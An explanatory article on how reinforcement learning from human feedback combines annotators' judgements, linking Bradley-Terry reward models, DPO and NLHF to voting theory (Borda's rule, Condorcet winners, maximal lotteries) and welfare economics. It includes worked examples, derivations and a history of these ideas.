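# Can voting theory and welfare economics improve reinforcement learning from human feedback?

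## What do RLHF, voting theory and welfare economics each do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A developer shows annotators pairs of answers, asks which is better, fits a scoring function to their choices, and then trains the model to write answers that score well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the primary strategy for fine-tuning large language models before release. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents much the same steps as the canonical method, alongside newer variants.

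Annotators often disagree, but training has to produce one model, so it combines their judgements by some rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule on purpose. Scholars have studied such rules since the eighteenth century. Voting theory, the core of a wider field called social choice theory, studies how to turn many people's rankings into one decision. Welfare economics studies how good an outcome is for a whole group, given how well each member fares under it. Researchers now propose using methods from both fields in RLHF, and judging those proposals requires some basic concepts from all three.

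### RLHF: from comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model, called the reference policy, that developers have trained on a large body of text and, usually, on examples of good answers. A policy is a model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual steps from there.

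For each prompt, developers sample two answers from the reference policy and ask an annotator to pick the better one. They record each judgement as the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

Next they fit a reward model, a neural network *r* that gives each answer a single score. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

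$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time; a lead of one point means winning 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of three points 95 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

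$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. Because only differences enter, adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The scores have no natural zero.

Finally, developers train the policy π to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

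$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) over the new policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. A larger weight β penalizes this difference more heavily. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those the annotators saw, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

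This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. So the ideal policy keeps the reference probabilities and multiplies each by exp(reward/β).

The ideal policy depends strongly on β. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and annotators split 55 to 45 between them. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(55/45), about 0.20. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives the favoured answer 55 per cent of the time, matching the annotators. With β at 0.1, it gives that answer about 88 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as β shrinks towards zero. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a flaw in how judgements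 are combined can look minor in the reward model but become large in the policy. In practice, a reinforcement-learning algorithm only approximates the ideal policy, so a theorem about the exact optimum may not describe the trained policy exactly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It uses the exact solution in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

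$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so a policy already implies a set of scores. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute, but it is identical for both answers in a pair and cancels in the difference. What remains is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) in place of the reward, and developers can minimise it directly on the comparison data, with no reinforcement learning. For the way training combines judgements this changes less than it might seem. DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons, so replacing the reinforcement-learning step with DPO does not by itself bring in a different voting rule.

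### Voting theory: from rankings to a decision

In a simple example, 100 annotators rank three candidate answers, A, B and C, to one prompt. Of the annotators, 55 rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. The prompt might come from a user asking whether to confront a difficult colleague, where A is blunt advice, B is gentle advice and C is a polite refusal to advise. The majority likes blunt advice best, and the minority would rather get no advice than blunt advice.

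Each annotator's ranking is a preference. A voting rule is a procedure that turns all the preferences into a single choice, ranking or lottery over the answers. An axiom is a requirement that a rule should meet in every case. For instance, if everyone prefers B to C, the rule should not place C above B. Much of voting theory is about which axioms a given rule meets and which axioms no rule can meet together.

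Many voting rules use only head-to-head results. The majority margin of one answer over another is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. In the example, A beats B by 55 to 45, a margin of 10, and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 100 to 0. An answer that beats every other answer head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, so A is the Condorcet winner here.

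Borda's rule, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, counts something else. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to the top one, one point to the next and none to the last. Dividing the total by the largest possible total gives the form that matters for RLHF: the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. For A that is the average of 0.55 and 0.55, or 0.55. For B it is the average of 0.45 and 1, or 0.725, and for C the average of 0.45 and 0, or 0.225. B wins comfortably, although a majority would rather have A. (Ordinary RLHF, under idealised conditions, ranks answers by this Borda score.)

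Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule stay closer to the majority contests. Copeland's rule ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where each disagreement is one annotator ordering one pair of answers the other way. The ranking A > B > C has 90 disagreements, B > A > C has 100, B > C > A has 110, and the other three have more than 110, so A again ranks first.

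People have long disagreed about whether A or B should win. Condorcet published a similar case with 81 voters in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats the dispute as unsettled. Supporters of the Condorcet winner argue that it is stable, because no challenger can defeat it by majority vote. Critics reply that counting victories ignores their size. Some of Condorcet's 81 voters form balanced groups whose rankings run in a circle, and the mathematician Donald Saari argues that these groups should cancel out. Removing them leaves 48 voters, who favour the Borda winner by 28 to 20. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that no rule that awards fixed points for each place in a ranking, and never more for a lower place than a higher one, always elects the Condorcet winner.

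Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If three annotators hold the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each annotator's are consistent. One response is to choose by a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. How often cycles arise depends heavily on the assumptions. With five candidates, seven voters and every ranking equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 21.5 per cent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry. Real ballots rarely record enough to show whether a cycle occurred, but the most comprehensive study of real elections that the entry cites found that cycles typically had not occurred.

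### Welfare economics: from utilities to a measure of the group's good

A ranking doesn't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The 55 annotators who put A above B would cast the same ballots whether they found the two almost equally good or found B nearly useless. Welfare economics adds utilities, where *u<sub>i</sub>(y)* is a number for how good answer *y* is for person *i*. This information is ordinal if only the order of the numbers is meaningful, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful too.

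A social welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one measure of how good an outcome is. (Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, gave the same name to a rule that turns rankings into a ranking, and some machine-learning texts follow him.) Three such functions recur in proposals for RLHF:

$$W_{\text{util}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(y), \qquad W_{\text{maximin}}(y) = \min_i u_i(y), \qquad W_{\text{Nash}}(y) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i(y)\Big)^{1/n}$$

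The utilitarian function is the average of people's utilities. Maximin uses only the lowest utility. Nash welfare, for positive utilities, is the geometric mean. Very low utilities for a few people reduce it more than they reduce the average, but it still depends on everyone else's utilities too. The table applies all three functions to the running example, with made-up utilities that fit the rankings.

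| Answer | Utility to each of the 55 | Utility to each of the 45 | Utilitarian | Maximin | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.21 |

A is best on the utilitarian measure and B is best on the other two. If the majority's utility for B rises from 0.4 to 0.9, nobody's ranking changes, so any voting rule that uses only rankings gives the same result. But B's average utility rises to 0.855, which makes B the utilitarian choice as well.

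These functions also require comparisons between people, though not all of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the utilitarian sum requires measuring one person's gain against another's loss, whereas maximin requires only comparing people's levels of utility to identify who is worst off. Nash welfare ranks answers the same way if all of one person's utilities double, but it depends on where each person's zero lies, and a Bradley-Terry score, as noted above, has no natural zero.

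Arrow's impossibility theorem shows why economists accept these demands. With three or more alternatives and only ordinal, non-comparable preferences, no rule can at once accept every possible set of rankings, always return a consistent group ranking, respect unanimity, rank each pair by people's preferences on that pair alone, and avoid making one person a dictator. Rules that can compare preferences between people can avoid this impossibility, but an annotator who clicks on the better of two answers doesn't indicate how much better it is.

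Annotators may not have stable utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms, including transitivity, behaves as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says RLHF relies on this result to justify a single score, but objects that essentially none of the conditions hold, because preferences drift during labelling, change with framing, and reduce several dimensions to one number. This weakens any literal reading of a reward as somebody's utility, as well as the rankings that voting theory starts from, which also assume settled preferences.

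### Error and disagreement

Annotators may disagree because some of them are wrong. If they are asked which of two summaries gets the facts right, there is a correct answer, and a tired or hurried annotator will sometimes miss it. Condorcet also studied this case. His jury theorem applies when voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and they err independently but are each right more than half the time. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty. If each annotator is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101.

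Averaging over more annotators reduces error mainly when their mistakes are independent. Casper and colleagues point out that these mistakes can be correlated. For example, people given the same instructions may all drift towards evasive answers. Averaging over more people does not remove a bias they share.

Annotators may also differ because they want different things. Someone who prefers gentle advice to blunt advice hasn't made a mistake, and collecting more labels only measures the split more precisely. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard reward modelling treats annotators as interchangeable and conflicting labels as noisy readings of a common truth. If that is right, it makes sense to train the policy to strongly favour A in the running example, since A is probably the better answer. But if the disagreement is real, that training gives 45 in every 100 people the answer they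 like least.

The usual training data cannot show which situation holds, because it records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer but not who the annotator was. If 55 per cent of labels favour A over B, they could come from 55 firm supporters and 45 firm opponents, or from 100 people who each waver and pick A 55 per cent of the time. Asking the same people twice would separate the two cases, because firm annotators would repeat their choice every time and wavering ones only about half the time.

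## Is alignment research reinventing what older fields already know?

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks alignment research is at least partly reinventing what older fields already know. He published an essay on this, *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, in his newsletter Interconnects in 2024. Some reinvention doesn't bother him because it does little harm. For example, people who train language models rediscover that PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, works well with large batches of data, which its earlier users knew. He worries more about reinvention in how RLHF collects human feedback. Social choice theorists already have a literature on choices such as who labels which answers, whether they give scores or rankings, and how many people judge each answer, though these can look like engineering details.

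Lambert offered his own case as evidence. He wrote, "I had no idea there were entire subfields of economics" devoted to these problems, until he attended a workshop on social choice and AI in Berkeley in December 2023. This slightly overstates his ignorance. Before the workshop, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) had already cited Arrow's impossibility theorem and the economist John Harsanyi's way around it, which is to compare people's utilities, but it gave the matter only one paragraph. Lambert knew the field's most famous negative result but had not come across the working methods that economists developed in response to it.

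Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made the case more fully in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which also grew out of the workshop. They argued that social choice can help developers avoid "naïve mistakes and reinventing the wheel". The twelve authors, including Lambert, are computer scientists, philosophers and a mathematician, among others. They point out that researchers in computational social choice have held a workshop every two years since 2006 and that many belong to the AI community, yet few had worked on aligning modern AI systems.

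### The questions a developer has to answer

Conitzer and colleagues treat the defaults of RLHF as open questions, including who gives the feedback. Developers have mostly recruited people through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, while social choice theorists study how to select a citizens' assembly that represents a whole population.

Another question is what form the feedback should take. It should be natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable in training. Comments in an open text box, for example, are natural and informative, but developers can't yet train on them directly. Sorting answers alphabetically would be natural and usable, but would reveal nothing about anyone's values.

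Then there is the question of how to combine the feedback, which the paper illustrates with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. Borda's rule gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. Here it removes C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs breaks a majority cycle by discarding the narrowest victory, which here is A's win over B, so B wins.

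The paper suggests two places to put an explicit rule for combining people's judgments, and calls the approach reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. In one version, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt and a voting rule merges the rankings before anyone fits a reward model. In the other, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, simulate a representative sample of people, and combine the predicted ratings with a social welfare function. Both are sketches of how training could work, and neither has yet been used to train a model. The paper also says that social choice theory will need new work before it fits problems of this kind.

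### Earlier calls

In OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to join alignment research, though not especially for voting theorists. They were mostly concerned with error and bias in individual judgement. For example, people's verdicts on how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally". They proposed testing alignment methods with only human participants until machines were good enough to take part, such as by having two people debate before a human judge.

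*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020), accepted by the journal in 2017, came much closer to Lambert's complaint. Baum examined two approaches to machine ethics. Coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have a very powerful AI work out what people would want if they were as smart as it was. Bottom-up ethics would have a machine learn its values from the people around it. Both are social choice procedures because they derive one set of values from many people, but Baum searched the two literatures by keyword and found only one brief discussion of social choice.

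Baum drew a less hopeful conclusion than Lambert did. A designer must decide whose views count (standing), how to find them out (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation), which are nearly the same questions that Conitzer and colleagues posed seven years later. Baum argued that designers can't leave these decisions to the procedure itself, because any vote on who may vote needs an initial electorate. In the United States, for example, women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Since different answers produce different "views of society", he thought that following society's view has a weak claim to moral authority, and that attention should go to the three decisions rather than to social choice as such. Developers can use voting theory to work out what follows from each rule, but they still have to defend the rule they pick.

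Mahendra Prasad's 2018 chapter *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem* names both fields in its title. Lambert and colleagues cite Prasad and Baum on the duty of organisations that deploy RLHF to say whose preferences they include and how they weigh them. So alignment researchers had references to social choice theory well before 2024, though few had followed them up.

### Tracing three ideas to their sources

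The result that ordinary RLHF, under idealised conditions, ranks answers by their Borda scores rests on an identity much older than RLHF. When Bradley-Terry scores fit a set of comparisons as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Halpern and colleagues find this identity in a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and two more authors had restated it by 1983. All of them assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. That assumption may suit a tournament, where each player has some level of skill, but it doesn't suit a population of people who want different things. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues published the connection to Borda voting in *Social Choice and Welfare*, in nearly the form that alignment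 researchers now use.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF. They credited similar work from 2014 by Rajkumar and Agarwal and identified their own addition as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is unavailable to the reward model, including who the annotator is. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved the theorem again for completeness and credited the 2023 paper. Mathematicians and statisticians made the outright rediscoveries in the 1950s. It is fairer to accuse alignment researchers of neglecting the older work than of reinventing it. Developers had been fitting reward models to pairwise comparisons since 2017, so for about six years they used something close to Borda's rule without calling it that or drawing on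 the long list of known objections to it.

Maximal lotteries are the clearest case of machine learning reinventing voting theory. In the three-answer Condorcet cycle described earlier, the maximal lottery gives each answer a one-third chance. No challenger can beat it on average, because each wins against one answer, loses to another by the same margin and ties with itself. According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced this solution and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically. Other researchers then reached it independently at least twice. One group of voting researchers called it the "game theory method". Machine-learning researchers working on dueling bandits, in which a program learns from repeated head-to-head comparisons, called it the "von Neumann winner", after the mathematician whose minimax theorem guarantees that it exists.

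Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a policy that no rival policy beats on average. With one prompt, a finite list of answers and no KL penalty, its solution is exactly a maximal lottery, a connection that Maura-Rivero and colleagues state in the title of their paper. But NLHF also added methods that weren't needed in Fishburn's work on maximal lotteries. A voting theorist can compute a maximal lottery by linear programming from a table of majority margins. Nobody can write out that table for every possible piece of text, so NLHF approximates the solution by training a model against earlier or current versions of itself, with a KL penalty.

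Reward models descend from random utility models, which alignment researchers borrowed openly. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value to a person plus a random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Louis Thurstone brought the approach to psychology in 1927, Duncan Luce gave a closely related account of choice in 1959, and Daniel McFadden developed random utility models for economics in 1974. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the model yields the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Researchers routinely cite Bradley and Terry in RLHF papers as the source of the loss function.

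Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the reward model a binary logit, the economists' term for a logit model with two options. He traces DPO's lineage from McFadden through John Rust's models of repeated decisions and then maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a 2008 method that infers goals from behaviour. This lineage is better evidence of shared mathematics than of direct influence. Lambert and colleagues observe that RLHF papers seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although it is closely related to fitting a reward model. They attribute this to RLHF having developed through engineering.

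RLHF developers have adopted Bradley and Terry's formula more readily than the warnings attached to it. Economists who estimate such models ask what the data can identify, meaning which conclusions hold under every explanation that fits the observed choices. Rawat stresses that comparisons identify reward differences only for the kinds of answers that annotators compared, so a fitted reward doesn't measure welfare without further assumptions. Economists also dispute whether anyone can add up different people's utilities at all. Lambert and colleagues note that RLHF developers routinely do so, with less rigour.

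### How training a model differs from holding an election

The best reply to the charge of reinvention is that the older theory answers a different question. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set the two problems side by side:

| | Social choice | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list, such as the candidates in an election | Samples from an unlimited set of prompts and answers |
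| Input | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every option | Comparisons of a few pairs, from annotators who may not represent the population |
| Result | One winner or a short list of winners | A score for any answer, including answers nobody has judged |
| Test of success | Axioms, or loss of utility, for these voters and options | Accuracy on new cases, or the quality of the policy trained on the scores |

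If an election had the aims of RLHF, each voter would compare only a few candidates, and the result would have to rate everyone who might ever stand, including people not on the ballot. Halpern and colleagues describe this gap as generalisation in three directions: from judged answers to new answers, from chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population. They add that the reward model is only an intermediate step towards the policy that people use. A reward model that satisfies a voting axiom can still lead to a policy that violates it.

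Dai and Fleisig divide RLHF's task into generalising from preferences and combining them, and say that RLHF research had worked almost exclusively on generalising. That focus is reasonable only if annotators don't seriously disagree. On their account, proponents of social choice are right that the research has neglected combining preferences, but they can't supply a ready-made method for doing so.

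Some voting axioms have no obvious use in RLHF. A rule against ties matters when exactly one candidate must take office, but much less when the output is a set of scores. Dai and Fleisig also consider strategic voting less pressing when there are so many options, though Conitzer and colleagues treat it as a serious concern. Other axioms need rewording. Dai and Fleisig reword unanimity to cover everyone in the population, including people who labelled nothing. If they all value one answer above another by more than some margin ε, the reward model should score that answer higher by more than ε, even if neither answer appeared in the training data.

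Rewording an axiom can also change what it requires. Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet requirement uses the average difference in people's utilities, which they describe as capturing the idea of majority preference. But the average can favour one option while the majority prefers another, as happens in the earlier example of blunt and gentle advice once the majority's utility for B rises to 0.9. The classical requirement still favours A, but B's average utility is 0.215 higher, so the reworded requirement favours B for any ε below 0.215. The reworded requirement is utilitarian, and theorems about the original do not automatically apply to it.

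### Which results carry over

Combining preferences is an ordinary voting problem when there is one prompt, a fixed list of answers and a known level of support for each answer against every other. The classical results, including the Borda result, then apply unchanged. So does the lesson that Conitzer and colleagues take from the work that followed Arrow: if a method uses only rankings and avoids giving power to a dictator, a small group or people with vetoes, the group's preference between two options must depend partly on other options. Borda's rule works this way, since an answer's score depends on which other answers are on the list. Maximal lotteries also keep their textbook properties. They give all the probability to the Condorcet winner when there is one, and adding an exact copy of an answer does not change the other answers' probabilities.

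The guarantees weaken once a reward model has to generalise. If each answer's score can be set independently, Bradley-Terry fitting respects unanimity, because Borda's rule does. A practical reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so raising one score moves others. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model with this restriction can rank two answers in the opposite order to every annotator, and Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result beyond the linear models of the original proof. A classical voting theorist would have had no reason to prove this, since nobody computes candidates' vote totals from shared parameters.

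Copies raise a similar difficulty, because voting theorists usually define copies, or clones, by how voters rank them, while language models produce paraphrases that annotators may rank slightly differently. Halpern and colleagues report that adding an approximate copy, however close, can shift even a maximal lottery, which is robust to exact copies. Procaccia and colleagues therefore had to develop a new definition of robustness to approximate copies and a new training loss to achieve it.

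Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what a method delivers, and applying the old theorem about it to RLHF would have given the wrong answer. Dai and Fleisig cite a 2006 result that Borda's rule has unbounded distortion in single-winner elections, but they warn that the concept would not transfer directly, partly because the classical analysis assumes that voters report their rankings without noise. Gölz and colleagues later showed that when annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and utilities lie between 0 and 1, the distortion of Borda's rule is finite. It grows no faster than the square of η, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. The noise helps because someone who barely prefers A to B will choose B almost half the time, so the win rates contain some information about how strongly people feel,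 which a noiseless ranking would hide.

The reference policy has no counterpart in an election. Suppose it gives the answer with the highest Borda score a probability of 10 per cent and a rival 90 per cent. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 higher and β is 1, ideal training raises that answer's probability only to about 12 per cent, so users will still mostly see the rival. A guarantee for the policy therefore needs a benchmark that allows for the KL penalty. Gölz and colleagues proved such a guarantee for NLHF. Its worst-case loss of utility remains the best possible when they compare it with the best policy that stays at least as close to the reference.

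## Which voting rule does ordinary RLHF already apply?

Ordinary RLHF ranks answers by their Borda scores, at least under idealised conditions. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the usual training objectives apply a particular voting rule even when their designers mean to stay neutral. The Borda ranking can be derived from the Bradley-Terry loss with a little calculus.

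### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda ranking

Take a single prompt, and let *D* be the distribution from which developers sample the answers they compare. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of annotators who prefer answer *y* to answer *z*. Suppose that developers know all these shares exactly, and that the reward model can give each answer any score, whatever scores it gives the others. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

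$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

Halpern and colleagues prove the result by working out where this loss is lowest. It helps to start with one pair of answers. Write *d* for r(y) − r(z) and *P* for P(y ≻ z). The pair adds one term to the loss for the people who prefer *y* and another for the people who prefer *z*:

$$-P \log \sigma(d) - (1-P)\log \sigma(-d)$$

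The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and σ(−d) equals 1 − σ(d), so the derivative of the pair's contribution with respect to *d* is

$$-P\,(1-\sigma(d)) + (1-P)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - P$$

This is the win rate that the scores predict for *y* against *z*, minus the actual win rate. Raising r(y) raises *d* equally in every pair that contains *y*, so the derivative of the whole loss averages these gaps over all the rivals:

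$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero for every answer that developers sample at all. The best-fitting scores r* therefore satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

In words, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is the identity that Zermelo found in 1929. (The average here includes the chance of drawing *y* against itself, which counts as a tie and adds the same amount to both sides.)

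An answer with score *t* has a predicted average win rate of f(t), the average of σ(t − r*(z)) over the rivals *z*. The function f is the same for every answer, and it always rises with *t* because the logistic function σ does. Since Borda(y) = f(r*(y)), one answer has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the running example, 55 annotators rank blunt advice (A) above gentle advice (B) above a refusal (C), and 45 rank them B, C, A. If developers sample the three answers equally often and count self-comparisons as ties, the Borda scores are 0.53 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.32 for C. Solving the equations above puts B's reward about 0.53 above A's and A's about 0.99 above C's. Those rewards imply that 63 per cent of annotators prefer B to A and 82 per cent prefer B to C, when the true figures are 45 and 100 per cent. The equations only require each answer's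 average win rate to match, and the two errors cancel in B's average.

The proof holds for any set of win rates, including cyclical ones, so annotators need not choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. But it assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. In practice, developers have a few comparisons of each answer, often only one, and their reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, which can break even the guarantees that Borda's rule provides. Developers who first replace each set of conflicting labels with the majority's verdict get Copeland's rule instead.

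If one answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as that answer's score rises, so no finite score is best. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty on large scores, with weight λ. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that an answer's actual average win rate then equals its predicted average win rate plus λ times its score. This sum still rises with the score, so the ranking is still Borda's.

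The ideal policy weights each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), so answers with higher Borda scores gain probability relative to those with lower scores. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 1, the ideal policy outputs B 55 per cent of the time, A 33 per cent and C 12 per cent. With β at 0.1, it outputs B more than 99 per cent of the time, although most annotators prefer A. DPO has the same effect under the same assumptions.

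### What Borda's rule rewards

Borda's rule favours answers that do fairly well against most rivals. Gentle advice wins in the example because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank blunt advice last. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also note the classic criticism that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Borda's rule might make chatbots too cautious, but the theorem alone can't show that it does, because annotators' tastes and instructions could produce the same caution.

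*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell) gives an example in which the compromise is hard to defend. Answer A gives 60 per cent of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0. Answer B gives 90 per cent a utility of 3 and the rest 1, and answer C gives everyone 2. A utilitarian would choose A, because its average utility is 6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A majoritarian would also choose A, because it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 90 to 10, which raises B's Borda score to 0.60, above A's 0.57, so RLHF would reward B most.

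They also show that Borda's rule differs from average utility because it converts each person's utilities to percentiles. An answer's Borda score is the share of answers that a person likes less, counting ties as half, averaged over all people. If a person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, moving from very good to superb barely changes the percentile, so Borda's rule gives less weight than a utilitarian would to very strong feelings in either direction. This protects the group against a few people with extreme preferences, but it also reduces the influence of people who have a great deal at stake.

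The paper illustrates the second problem with a hypothetical assistant for students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information could determine whether they can afford to go. RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. "Broadly acceptable" describes where people place an answer in their rankings, so such an answer can still seriously harm a minority. With only two answers to compare, the Borda winner is just the majority's choice.

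Borda's rule and average utility rank answers in the same order if people's utilities for each answer differ from the population average only by random deviations that are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This holds under mild conditions on the distribution, which the normal distribution meets. These assumptions are close to treating annotators as noisy judges of a common truth. They fail when some answers, such as blunt advice, divide people much more than others do.

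The form of the data also limits which other rules developers can use. Pairwise comparisons show how often one answer beats another, but not where an answer stands in anyone's full ranking. Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that, among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, Borda's is essentially the only one that developers can compute from these pairwise win rates. A rule that counts only first places, for instance, would need richer feedback. Pairwise win rates are enough for Copeland's rule, which doesn't award points by place.

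### Hidden context and distributional preference learning

In the grant example, the hidden context is a user's income. An annotator's mood or the instructions they were given can also be hidden context. In each case the reward model must produce one score, and it averages over the missing information using Borda's rule.

Siththaranjan and his co-authors proposed a reward model that shows where this averaging takes place. Under distributional preference learning (DPL), the model gives each answer a spread of possible scores. They built two versions. One outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and predicts that *y* beats *z* with probability

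$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them or why. The spread is meant to capture disagreement, so it shouldn't vanish as data accumulates, as uncertainty from a small sample would.

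The statistic r² summarises how much hidden context a dataset contains. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from the spread of scores within each answer. An r² of 1 would mean that hidden context has no effect.

To test the method on language, the researchers used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets gets no label showing which standard applied to which pair. In the original data, though, it could infer the standard from the prompts, because those in the harmlessness set were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the original standard instead, it agreed with the human labels 63 per cent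 of the time, which they say is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

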